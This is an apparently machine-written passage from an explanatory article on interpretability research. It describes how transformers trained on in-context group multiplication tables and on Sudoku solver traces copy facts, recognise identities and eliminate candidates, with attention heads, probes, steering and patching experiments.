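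When nothing matches, the head still has to attend somewhere, and attending to its own position can keep it from promoting a wrong letter. In a group, "kd=" has only one answer, but with the false duplicate in the last row, both facts match exactly and the head promotes both letters. This shows that the head does not test its answer for consistency with the rest of the table.

### When the reversed fact has a different answer

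Copying from a reversed fact is valid only if the two elements commute. In the symmetries of a triangle, a rotation followed by a reflection differs from the same reflection followed by the rotation. If r is the rotation and s the reflection, the context might contain "sr=u", and head 3.6 would copy u as the answer to "rs=" even though the correct answer is t.

Todd and colleagues measured this on sequences drawn only from dihedral groups. When an exact fact was available, the head's top token was correct more than 99% of the time. When only the reversed fact was available, this fell to 32.5%, although the top token was still the one the head attended to most in 97% of cases. The head therefore still copied reliably, but the copied answer was often wrong for the query. Blind copying should have roughly this success rate, because a reversed fact gives the right answer only when the two elements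 commute. Among ordered pairs of different elements, 40% commute in D₃, 57% in D₄ and 33% in D₅.

The whole network does much better. On the test set for commutative copying, which includes both cyclic and dihedral groups, it scored 98% with 50 facts in the context and 99% with 100. If all eleven training groups were equally common in the test set, always copying the reversed answer would be right only about 85% of the time. Something else in the network must often override head 3.6.

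On their project website, Todd and colleagues attribute the correction to the network's other mechanisms. These are most likely two other heads in the last layer, which lower the logit of any letter that is already the answer to a fact with the same left or right symbol as the query. In the example, the wrong answer u occurs once in the row of r and once in the column of s. Either fact would rule out u, and longer contexts are more likely to contain at least one of them.

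A rough calculation agrees with this explanation. Suppose each sequence uses just one of the eleven groups, the facts are random draws from its table, and the network copies the reversed answer unless the context rules it out, in which case it answers correctly. The expected accuracy is then close to the measured accuracy except in the shortest contexts:

| Facts in the context | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
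|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 92% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% |
| 25 | 93% | 95% |
| 50 | 97% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

This is weak evidence, because real sequences often mix several groups, and any correction that improves with more context would produce a similar curve. Todd and colleagues do not report an experiment that identifies the correction. One could test the two elimination heads by disabling them on queries whose elements do not commute. If these heads supply the correction, the network should go back to answering u.

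### Recognizing the identity

When there is nothing to copy, the identity rule may still apply. In the earlier example, "dc=c" shows that d is the identity, so the answer to "dp=" is p.

Todd and colleagues found that the network solves such queries by combining two effects. Head 3.1 promotes both symbols in the query, which they call *query promotion*. Head 3.6, the copying head, attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers the identity's logit, which they call *identity demotion*. The numbers below are invented to show how the two effects combine:

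| | d | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After head 3.1 promotes d and p | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| After head 3.6 demotes d | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In a group, the answer can be one of the query's own symbols only if the query contains the identity, so query promotion would be harmful on most other queries. Query promotion alone leaves two candidates. Early in training, the network had learned to promote the query's symbols but not yet to demote the identity, and it solved about half of the identity queries.

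The same head both copies answers and demotes the identity, which is surprising because a head applies the same matrices W_V and W_O wherever it attends. The difference must come from what earlier layers have written at the positions it reads. In "dc=c", for example, the head lowers the logit of d, although the answer is c. Some earlier component has presumably marked this fact as one that reveals the identity, but Todd and colleagues do not say which.

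The two-part account also implies that the network should do worse on "dd=" when d is the identity than on other identity queries, unless another mechanism helps. In this query, promotion and demotion both act on d, which is the correct answer. Todd and colleagues report only a combined score for identity queries, so this prediction remains untested.

### Controlling the two parts separately

To test whether the two effects are separate, Todd and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes identity queries from others. They collected the output of the last attention layer at the final "=" of 1,000 sequences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction, v₁, clearly separated queries with an identity element from those without, regardless of the group or letters involved.

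The researchers then steered the network by adding 5v₁ to the attention output on 5,000 queries without an identity element. The network normally answers such a query with a letter that isn't in it. With steering, it answered with one of the query's two letters 99.2% of the time, and the two letters had nearly equal logits. Steering had turned on query promotion without specifying which letter to demote.

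To supply the missing information, they also replaced a random fact in the context with a false one. For the query "kd=", the fact "kh=h" makes k look like the identity, so the network should answer d. The fact "hd=h" makes d look like the identity, so the network should answer k. The results were:

| Added direction | False fact marks as identity | Predicted behaviour | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
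| +5v₁ | none | answer with either query symbol | 99.2% |
| +5v₁ | the left symbol | answer with the right symbol | 96.1% |
| +5v₁ | the right symbol | answer with the left symbol | 79.6% |
| −v₁ | either symbol | give the original, correct answer | 97.0% |

The second and third rows show that the false facts determine which query symbol the network chooses. Both scores are well above the 50% expected from random choice between the two symbols. Nobody has explained why marking the right symbol works less well. In the last row, a false identity fact often misleads the unsteered network into answering with one of the query's symbols. Steering away from the identity queries removes most of these errors, which suggests that the false fact causes errors largely by activating query promotion.

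These experiments are stronger evidence than the separation between the two kinds of query alone, but head 3.1 is probably only part of the mechanism for query promotion. The vector v₁ is the same for every query, so if it acted on the logits directly, it would raise the same letters every time, but it raises whichever two letters are in the query. Only the last MLP layer and the unembedding come after the point where Todd and colleagues added v₁, so the MLP probably combines it with information about the query's letters. Todd and colleagues do not analyze the MLP's contribution.

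### Whether all of this is copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads can copy patterns approximately as well as exactly, so that a head that has seen A\* followed by B\* can respond to a similar token A by predicting a similar token B. They suggested that approximate copying might explain most *in-context learning* in large language models, meaning the improvement in predictions as the text gets longer. In small models without MLP layers, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence for their role. They describe the evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

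Literal copying can't explain the algebra network's success on held-out queries, but approximate copying might. Todd and colleagues accept that copying from a reversed fact is a form of approximate copying, but argue that identity recognition and elimination are different in kind. They acknowledge that other researchers had already found heads in language models that suppress tokens. They consider their finding new because the suppression here depends entirely on relations the network infers from the context, not on any fixed meaning of the tokens.

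Identity recognition is arguably a form of approximate copying. The query "dp=" resembles the fact "dc=c" because both begin with d. In the fact, the answer is the same as the right symbol. If the network copies this relation instead of the letter c, it answers p. The components also resemble those used for copying. Head 3.1 carries letters from the query to the output, and head 3.6 finds a relevant earlier fact, as it does when copying.

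However, "approximate copying" explains little if copying any relation counts, because that would include almost every use of context. The hypothesis becomes testable if we specify what the network copies. If it copies the relation "the answer is the right symbol" from "dc=c", which shows that d is the identity, it should answer the query "pd=" with d, which is wrong. A network that promotes both query symbols and demotes the identity should answer p, which is correct. Reporting accuracy separately for contexts that reveal the identity only on the opposite side from the query would distinguish the two accounts. The steering results already favour the two-part account, because query promotion and the choice of which letter to demote can be controlled separately, whereas copying a single relation would determine both together.

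In language models, the importance of copying depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting artificial token sequences from context. Disabling all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

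Akyürek and colleagues also found that matching explained most of their networks' behaviour, even though a network could have inferred the strings' hidden structure. Each string came from an automaton, a machine that moves between hidden states. The pair-matching head did not seem to prefer earlier positions where the automaton had been in the same state. They measured how far a large transformer's predictions were from those of other methods, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.21 from a method that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest method, at 0.16, learned how to combine counts for contexts of different lengths.

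Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) present evidence against the view that in-context learning grows out of literal copying in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model but ignored its errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens. This removed much of the training signal that favors copying. The model repeated random sequences with 66% lower accuracy than a normally trained model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on repetition in the first 5,000 training steps, so learning from fewer tokens does not alone explain the drop.

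Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers need not appear in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The average scores were similar, at 19.5% for the model trained with less copying and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, however, the correct answer also appeared among the prompt's examples, so a model could benefit from copying it. When they excluded those cases, the model trained with less copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. They trained a third model with a stricter version of the method, which also ignored errors on tokens predictable from near-identical ones, such as "National" with and without a preceding space. With the same cases excluded, the third model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where their scores differed by a statistically significant amount.

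A model can therefore learn to use examples in its context without becoming good at literal copying. The experiment is less informative about the algebra network, which must get all its information about the letters from the context. To answer "Cairo", a model needs stored knowledge, and the examples only indicate which knowledge to use. The training method also weakened copying without eliminating it, and both models scored low.

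The attention heads that remained are more relevant to the algebra network. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads in each model that most consistently attended to the token an induction head would copy. Two of the ten lowered that token's logit in the ordinary model, compared with six in the model trained with less copying. A head that finds a matching position can therefore suppress the token there instead of copying it.

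## Eliminating answers with the cancellation law

In Todd and colleagues' algebra network, heads 3.2 and 3.4 probably correct the copying head's mistakes. They demote letters that already occur in the query's row or column of the multiplication table. If the network also tracks which letters belong to the query's group, it can find the answer by elimination.

### The rule and a worked example

The rule subtracts one set from another:

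answer = closure set − cancellation set

Elimination gives an answer when exactly one letter remains. Suppose the context contains the facts "mk=m", "mm=r", "tr=m" and "rr=k", and the query is "mr=".

1. The closure set contains every letter that occurs in a fact with m or r. All four facts qualify, so the set is {k, m, r, t}.
2. The cancellation set contains the answers of facts with m on the left or r on the right. "mk=m" and "mm=r" have m on the left, which rules out m and r. "tr=m" and "rr=k" have r on the right, which rules out m and k. The set is {k, m, r}.
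3. Subtracting it from the closure set leaves t.

In the multiplication table, the four facts fill part of the query's row and column:

| | k | m | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k** | | | | |
| **m** | m | r | **?** | |
| **r** | | | k | |
| **t** | | | m | |

The row of m already contains m and r, and the column of r contains k and m, so only t fits in the empty cell. The letters stand for the positions of the four-position clock (k is no turn, m a quarter, r a half and t three quarters), but the rule works without knowing what they stand for.

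Removing a single fact can leave the rule without an answer:

| Removed fact | Closure set | Cancellation set | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | k, m, r, t | k, m, r | t |
| mk=m | k, m, r, t | k, m, r | t |
| mm=r | k, m, r, t | k, m | r or t |
| rr=k | k, m, r, t | m, r | k or t |
| tr=m | k, m, r | k, m, r | nothing |

Elimination still works without "mk=m", because "tr=m" also rules out m. Without "rr=k", elimination leaves both k and t possible, although the remaining facts do determine the answer in a group. "mk=m" shows that k is the identity. If mr were k, then m and r would be inverses, so rm would also be k. Multiplying both sides of tr = m by m on the right would then give t = mm = r, but t and r are different elements, so the answer must be t. This argument needs the identity, inverses and associativity, whereas elimination needs only the rule against repeats.

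Without "tr=m", the rule fails because t no longer occurs in the context. Adding "kt=t" would put t back, but in a fact that contains neither m nor r. Todd and colleagues' program for measuring coverage would still find no answer, because it collects letters only from facts that contain one of the query's symbols. A solver that followed the chain from m to k and from k to t would find the answer. In long contexts, the two ways of collecting letters almost always give the same set, so good performance there doesn't show which one the network uses.

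### How many facts elimination needs

Every wrong letter occurs once in the query's row and once in its column, so two different facts can rule it out. In a group with n elements, a held-out context can contain n² − 2 different facts, because it leaves out the queried fact and its reverse. The probability that a particular wrong letter survives K randomly drawn facts is therefore

(1 − 2/(n² − 2))ᴷ.

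Elimination needs all n − 1 wrong letters to be ruled out. For sequences that use a single group and a query with two different symbols, the chance that this happens is:

| Elements in the group | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 | 21% | 76% | 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 28% | 86% |

This fits the network's held-out accuracy, which became nearly perfect after 75 to 100 facts on the smaller dihedral groups but only after about 200 on D₅, which has ten elements. The identity rule and guessing between the last few candidates can explain at least part of the difference between this accuracy and the percentages in the table.

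### Promoting the members of a group

The network must predict every token in a sequence, including the right-hand symbol of each fact. After the left-hand symbol h, any letter of the same group is equally likely to come next. The best prediction therefore gives them all the same probability, so training rewards the network for learning which letters are in the same group.

Todd and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence that mixes two groups. When the last fact began with h, the network assigned high and nearly equal logits to c, e, f, h, n and p, the letters that had occurred with h. When they replaced that h with b, the network assigned the high logits to a, b, i and l. They also tested 2,000 random sequences of 200 facts. In every case, if K letters of the group had appeared so far, the K highest logits belonged to exactly those letters.

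Early in training, the network makes the same kind of prediction after "=", where it should give the answer. It spreads its probability almost evenly over the letters of the group until it learns better strategies. Todd and colleagues conclude that the network reuses the same circuitry in both places. Closure is also easier to learn than the full task. A network 256 numbers wide scored 97.7% on closure but answered 61.3% of held-out queries correctly.

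### Demoting answers that are already in use

Head 3.2 handles the query's row, and head 3.4 handles its column. At the final "=", head 3.2 puts on average 74.4% of its attention on the answers of facts that share the query's left symbol. Head 3.4 puts 57.1% on the answers of facts that share the query's right symbol. In the worked example, head 3.2 would attend to the answers m and r, and head 3.4 to m and k.

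These percentages are far above what uniform attention would produce. Each fact has five tokens, including the comma, only one of which is the answer. Even if half of all facts shared the query's left symbol, a head that attended equally to every token would put only 10% of its attention on their answers.

Direct logit attribution shows that both heads demote these answers. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this produces a set difference. Suppose closure raises the logit of every letter in the group by 4, and each elimination head lowers a letter's logit by 6 times the share of attention that the letter receives:

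| | t | k | r | m | letters of other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Head 3.2 (row) | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Head 3.4 (column) | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Adding up the contributions gives t the highest logit, so the network doesn't have to store an explicit list of remaining candidates.

This arithmetic also shows how the network could depart from the exact rule. Under the rule, a fact has the same effect whether it appears once or ten times. But a head's attention weights add up to one, so frequent facts can reduce the attention that rare ones receive. If the context contained "mk=m" nine times and "mm=r" once, and head 3.2 attended equally to each occurrence, r would receive a tenth of its attention. The logit of r would then fall by only 0.6, leaving it just below the logit of t. If the heads work this way, the network's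 errors should mostly involve letters that only one fact rules out, when that fact is rarely repeated.

The evidence for the two heads is their attention patterns and their direct effects on the logits. Todd and colleagues do not report switching off either head to see which errors follow. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this test to similar heads in a network trained on Sudoku.

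### Locating the two sets

The causal evidence concerns the whole attention layer. Todd and colleagues used subspace interventions to patch the closure set or cancellation set from one run into another. They searched the outputs of attention layers, MLP layers and whole layers for subspaces of 2 to 32 dimensions.

For the closure set, patching about 16 dimensions in the output of the last attention layer produced the expected answer in 99.9% of cases. The alphabet has 16 letters, so we would expect about this many dimensions if the network stored one value per letter, indicating whether the letter belongs to the group. Patching subspaces in most other places had little effect. One in the output of the preceding layer reached about 70% but needed more dimensions.

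The cancellation set also needed about 16 dimensions in the last attention layer. Accuracy was nearly perfect when Todd and colleagues excluded queries that contain the identity, but only about 75% when they included them. Of the failures, 99.9% involved either a sequence that ended in an identity query or an intervention that should have turned an ordinary query into one. For example, patching might leave only r as the answer to "mr=", which would make m the identity. The network normally answers identity queries by promoting both query symbols and demoting the identity. Changing the cancellation set doesn't activate that mechanism, which is probably why the intervention fails.

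These failures help to answer the objection that a trained subspace can force almost any answer. This subspace could not, even though it was trained to, and it failed where the steering experiments had already pointed to a separate mechanism. Todd and colleagues also swapped the two subspaces, using the one trained for closure to transfer the cancellation set and the one trained for cancellation to transfer the closure set, and neither produced the right answers. However, an untrained network or a deliberately wrong rule would be a stronger control than either of these tests.

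Todd and colleagues also trained a probe for each letter to find out what the subspaces contain:

| | Closure subspace | Cancellation subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Question for each letter | Is it in the closure set? | Is it in the cancellation set? |
| Probe accuracy | 91–96% | 77–87% |
| Average cosine similarity with the letter's output direction | +0.38 | −0.17 |

The *output direction* is the letter's vector in the unembedding matrix. Moving the residual stream along it raises that letter's logit. The similarities have the expected signs, since closure should promote letters and cancellation should demote them. Both are weak, but two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A probe is trained to separate two classes, so its direction need not be the one the network uses to change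 its logits. The last MLP layer also lies between this subspace and the unembedding, and may transform the signal further.

The probes for cancellation are wrong about a letter 13% to 23% of the time, while the interventions almost always work. Both can be true because the network only has to give the correct letter the highest logit, which it can do without clearly marking every other letter. If the elimination heads divide their attention as in the calculation above, a letter from a rare fact leaves only a weak signal, which a probe could easily miss.

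The probe for the letter that never stood for an identity element during training had the lowest accuracy, 77%, while the probes for the other 15 letters reached at least 81%. That letter's direction in the cancellation subspace also differs from the others. Todd and colleagues suggest that its special treatment in training may be responsible. If so, the rule the network learned is not perfectly symmetric under renaming of the letters.

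### Elimination in tables that are not groups

Todd and colleagues found a different kind of evidence in quasigroups, whose tables are Latin squares. The network never answered more than about half of all held-out queries correctly, but on those for which elimination leaves a single answer, its accuracy approached 100% at about 50 facts, as high as on groups from the training data.

This is strong evidence that the network has learned a rule that doesn't depend on the training groups. In principle, it could answer queries about familiar groups by recognizing a table and filling in the missing product, but a random Latin square almost never matches a group table. The network couldn't rely on the identity rule or associativity there either. The selected queries can be answered using just the property they share with groups, which is that no letter repeats in a row or column. Guessing among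 the letters of the table would produce a much lower score.

Training on a Latin square is not enough for a network to learn this rule. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on part of a single table with 97 symbols whose meanings stayed fixed. When the table was modular addition with its rows, columns and answers relabelled, the networks first memorized the visible cells and then generalized, with a median accuracy of 100% on the hidden ones. On an irregular Latin square assembled at random, they memorized the visible cells but got less than 0.14% of the hidden ones right.

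Random guessing among 97 symbols would be right about 1% of the time. As Gu and colleagues point out, a network can do worse than chance by choosing symbols that already occur in the same row or column, which are always wrong. Eliminating those symbols would have done better than chance. If half of the table were visible, for example, elimination would rule out about three quarters of the 96 wrong symbols, leaving about 25 candidates and an accuracy of about 4%. A network that sees only one table can reduce its training error by memorizing it. In the algebra task, the tables change with every sequence, but the rule against repeats holds in all of them.

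Gu and colleagues also prove that when any learner sees a fixed fraction of a uniformly random Latin square, its chance of reaching any fixed level of accuracy on the hidden cells goes to zero as the square grows. This limit applies to elimination partly because the number of surviving candidates grows with the size of the square. A low overall score on quasigroups may therefore reflect missing information rather than a failure to use the rule, so the selected queries are the better test.

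The two quasigroup scores are still hard to reconcile if the tables were small. With eight elements, as in the unseen groups from the same experiment, elimination would determine the answer to about 99% of queries after 200 random facts. If the network answered nearly all of these correctly, its overall accuracy could not stay at 50%. Either the quasigroups were larger, or accuracy on the decidable queries drops again in long contexts. Misleading facts that seem to reveal an identity could contribute to this drop. Measuring accuracy on decidable queries at 200 facts would distinguish these explanations.

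### The fall in long contexts

On the cancellation test set, which uses groups, accuracy rises from 57% with 5 facts in context to 97% with 50, then falls to 76% with 200.

The rise occurs because longer contexts can rule out more letters. Five facts can rule out at most five letters, so they can't decide a query in a group with more than six elements, and six of the eleven training groups are larger than that. In a group of ten elements, the query's row and column contain 18 other cells, which all fit in a context of 25 facts.

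Beyond that point, a longer context adds no information that elimination could use, but this doesn't explain why accuracy falls. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since the network was trained on sequences of 200 facts, still copies perfectly at that length, and becomes more accurate on ordinary held-out queries from larger groups as the context grows.

One possible cause is the way softmax distributes attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when a transformer has a finite vocabulary, its attention must spread out as the number of items increases. A head trained to pick the largest of up to 16 items focused sharply in sets of that size, but spread its attention almost evenly over much larger ones. This matters less for elimination than for finding a single item, because an elimination head is supposed to spread its attention over many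 facts. For example, repeating every fact in a context once doubles both the relevant and the irrelevant positions, so each letter's share of the attention stays the same.

The kind of text that fills the context may matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five language models with up to 3 billion parameters on finding one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a longer text. With neutral filler, the most thoroughly tested model answered at least 96% of questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. When statements of the same form replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. The models did worse when the correct statement received less attention, but Liu did not intervene on attention to test whether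 this was the cause.

The algebra test contains no contradictory facts, but it may create a similar competition in head 3.6, the copying head. In Todd and colleagues' printed example, every fact partially matches the query because it has the query's left symbol on its left or the query's right symbol on its right. When there is nothing to copy, head 3.6 often attends to its own position. If that position received 100 times as much weight as each partial match, ten partial matches would receive 9% of the head's attention in total, and 200 would receive 67%. The head would then begin to promote the answers of those facts, which are the letters that heads 3.2 and 3.4 need to demote.

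This hypothesis would also explain why ordinary held-out contexts cause less trouble. In a group of ten elements, only about 37 of 200 random facts would be partial matches, and they would draw 27% of the attention. In C₃, about 114 would be partial matches, and they would draw 53%. Held-out accuracy does decline in longer contexts only for very small groups. This is weak evidence, because contexts with so many repeats are also rare in training, and that alone could cause errors. To test the hypothesis, one could prevent head 3.6 from attending to partial matches. If it is right, accuracy at 200 facts should return to roughly its level at 50.

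### Missing parts of the circuit

Todd and colleagues do not identify the heads that build the closure set. The intervention on the output of the preceding layer suggests that the network has assembled part of the set before the last layer, but it does not show how. It is also unclear how heads 3.2 and 3.4 find the right facts. Like the copying head, they can do this only if an earlier head has recorded each fact's symbols at the position of its answer.

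About a quarter of head 3.2's attention and over two fifths of head 3.4's go to positions outside the pattern described above. The cancellation subspace covers the output of the whole attention layer, so other heads may also contribute to it. Ranking heads by their individual effects could easily miss them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where the task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Four heads together keep later heads from choosing the wrong name. They are critical for accuracy, but a fast method that scores each connection separately rated them so low that it removed some from the circuit.

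The same problem would affect tests on heads 3.2 and 3.4, because they can rule out the same letter. In the worked example, head 3.4 demotes both m and k, so switching off head 3.2 should remove only the demotion of r. The network should then split its probability between r and t. Switching off head 3.4 should make it split its probability between k and t instead.

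## The same elimination rule in a network trained on Sudoku

Sudoku players eliminate answers in much the same way as Todd and colleagues' algebra network. A solved Sudoku grid is a 9-by-9 Latin square in which each digit also occurs exactly once in each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes. The cancellation law makes every finite group's table a Latin square too, so such a table already has two thirds of the properties of a Sudoku grid, as Mersereau and Ward (2020) remark in *Magic Cayley-Sudoku Tables*.

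Sometimes we can get the remaining third by reordering the table. Boden and Ward (2020), in *The Heritage of Cayley-Sudoku Tables*, give the example of addition on a clock with nine positions, 0 to 8. If the rows keep their usual order and the columns follow the order 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, the table is a valid Sudoku grid. Suppose most of this grid is empty and we want to fill the cell in row 4 and column 7, which corresponds to the query "4+7=". The cell's box covers rows 3 to 5 and columns 1, 4 and 7. The grid already contains these digits:

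| Region | Digits already there | As facts |
|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 0, 1, 3 | 4+5=0, 4+6=1, 4+8=3 |
| Column 7 | 5, 6, 8 | 7+7=5, 8+7=6, 1+7=8 |
| The cell's box | 4, 7 | 3+1=4, 3+4=7 |

The row and column rule out six digits and leave 2, 4 and 7. The cancellation law cannot eliminate any more, because neither of the last two facts has 4 on the left or 7 on the right. The box rule excludes 4 and 7, so the answer is 2. Sudoku players call a cell with only one remaining candidate a *naked single*.

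Sudoku is simpler than the algebra task in one respect, because the candidates are always the same nine digits and the solver needs no closure set. But it is also harder, because the solver must find a cell that it can fill, whereas an algebra query specifies which cell of the table to fill.

### Learning from a solver's steps

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained an eight-layer transformer to write out Sudoku solutions one cell at a time. The network completely solved 7.2% of puzzles when the training solutions ran from the top left of the grid to the bottom right. Training on solutions in the order a solver program had filled the cells raised this to 87.18%, or 94.21% when the network could explore several continuations at once. The solver used seven strategies common among human players,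 but the training data included only the digits the solver placed.

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, used a solver with simpler rules. It fills naked singles and *hidden singles*, which are digits that fit in only one cell of a row, column or box. When neither rule applies, it guesses, and it backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. The researchers also gave each placement, such as a 9 in row 3 and column 5, its own token, making 9 · 9 · 9 = 729 tokens. Each token has the same meaning in every puzzle.

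Kniazev and Fijalkow, in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a network of the same size on solver traces in this format. Each trace lists a puzzle's clues and then the solver's placements, guesses and retreats. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the network correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 new grids. The researchers then examined how the network represents the board and how it fills naked singles.

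### What probes can read

Shah and colleagues had already found signs that such networks keep track of candidates. They made their network choose a digit for each empty cell, including cells it would not have filled next, and compared the solver's candidates for that cell with the same number of the network's highest-scoring digits. The average overlap was 93% when 35 cells were filled and 99% when 75 were filled. Although they call this probing, they read the candidates from the network's output scores and did not train a classifier on its activations. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents candidates internally.

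Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the residual stream at the end of the clues, before the network had placed any digits:

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| The candidates for a cell | 729 | 100% in layers 4 to 6 |
| The digits present in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% in the middle layers |

The paper concludes that the network organizes the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of by cells. But a candidate set, meaning the digits that could go in a cell, also belongs to a single cell, and the probes read it perfectly in layers 4 to 6. It is more precise to contrast a cell's candidates with the digit it contains.

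Arithmetic explains this contrast. For the digit 7 and a given cell, let r, c and b be 1 if the cell's row, column and box, respectively, contain a 7, and 0 otherwise. In an empty cell, 7 is a candidate exactly when r + c + b = 0. A linear probe can compute this sum if the network stores r, c and b as directions. The probe can't reliably determine from the sum whether the cell contains a 7, because a sum of 3 may come from a 7 in the cell itself or from 7s elsewhere in its row, column and box.

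A probe with only this information could predict the digit in a filled cell by choosing one that is present in all three of the cell's regions, guessing if several qualify. By a rough calculation, it would be right about 81% of the time in a puzzle with 24 clues. The plateau at 80% is therefore about what we would expect if this position held information about regions and nothing else about the contents of cells. The network may not need to copy the contents there, since its attention heads can still read the clues.

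The angles between the candidate probes support the same explanation. Suppose each candidate direction is the negated sum of three region directions that have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Then, for the same digit, the candidate directions of two cells that share only a row have one of their three components in common, so their cosine similarity is 1/3. The similarity should be 2/3 for cells that share both a row and a box, and 0 for cells that share no region. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02 in layer 6.

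The region directions are also stable. Probes trained on any one of layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on the other three, while probes trained on layers 1 to 3 do not transfer to later layers. As the network fills the grid, the probes' fixed thresholds become inaccurate, but the same directions still separate present digits from absent ones.

### Making a digit appear to be placed

To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards and the network's preferred next placement on each, for example a 7 in some cell. They also ran the network on the board with that 7 already in place. They then patched the activation's components along the directions for "7 in this row", "7 in this column" and "7 in this box" from the second run into the first. If the network uses the directions, it should now treat 7 as ruled out in that cell.

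Patching layer 4 lowered the placement's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8. Patching changed the network's top prediction in about 99% of cases at every layer except one, where the figure was 95%.

The change in the top prediction is weaker evidence than the large fall in the logit. A board often has several naked singles, and the network divides its probability among them, so even a small disturbance could put a different one first. Patching the earliest layers also changed the top prediction almost every time, even though the network has not yet formed the stable region directions there. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report the effect of patching random directions of the same size. The new top prediction was still a legal placement on the original board in 60% to 76% of cases, so the patch usually left the network able to make a sensible move.

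A study of another Sudoku network shows why random directions are a useful control. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a recurrent network that repeatedly revises a complete draft of the solution. Linear probes detected properties of the draft, such as repeated digits, with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions affected performance no more than removing random ones. This does not contradict Kniazev and Fijalkow's result, because they studied a different network and probed different properties. Their case also rests on experiments with individual heads and neurons.

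### Suppressing digits and choosing a cell

Several attention heads in the middle layers specialize in particular parts of the grid, some in one box and others in three neighbouring rows or columns. If a column already contains a 7, a head that covers it lowers the logits of all placements of 7 in that column; otherwise, the head raises them.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three of these heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many puzzles. If a head normally suppresses illegal placements in its region, their logits should rise:

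| Head's region | Change in illegal placements there | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The effect is confined to the region that each head covers, which makes general damage to the network an unlikely explanation.

The network has largely determined which digit belongs in each naked single before the final MLP layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream entering that layer for about 1.07 million naked singles. In 98.77% of cases, the correct digit scored highest of the nine possible digits for its cell.

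The final MLP layer then helps to choose the cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that 91 of 3,456 neurons each respond when one particular cell has exactly one candidate. Every cell has such a neuron, and ten have two. When a neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine placements in its cell almost equally and barely affects other cells. The correct digit already scores higher than the others in that cell, so the neuron doesn't have to single it out.

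An example with invented numbers shows why an equal boost is useful. Suppose cell A has one candidate and cell B has two, and all three placements have a logit of 10. If the other placements are negligible, each of the three has a probability of one third, although only the placement in A is certain to be right. Adding 3 to the logit of every placement in A multiplies its candidate's unnormalized weight by about 20, which raises that candidate's probability to about 91%.

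To test the neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards with two naked singles. For the cell that the network was about to fill, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average, or did this for both neurons if the cell had two. The correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66, so the intervention affected the intended cell and left the alternative available.

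The boost from a neuron's output weights averages 3.0 logits, much less than the 11.4 lost in this experiment. The first figure leaves out the neuron's activation, which multiplies the output weights to give the neuron's contribution. An activation of about 4 would account for the difference.

The account is incomplete. A digit that occurs in both the row and the column removes only one candidate, so a neuron can't count the candidates by adding up the region signals. Some earlier step must combine the signals for each digit, and Kniazev and Fijalkow do not trace it. They also do not explain how the network finds hidden singles or decides what to guess.

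### Elimination without changing meanings

The Sudoku network learned elimination even though all 729 of its placement tokens have fixed meanings, unlike the letters in the algebra task. A network can therefore learn this rule without tokens whose meanings vary.

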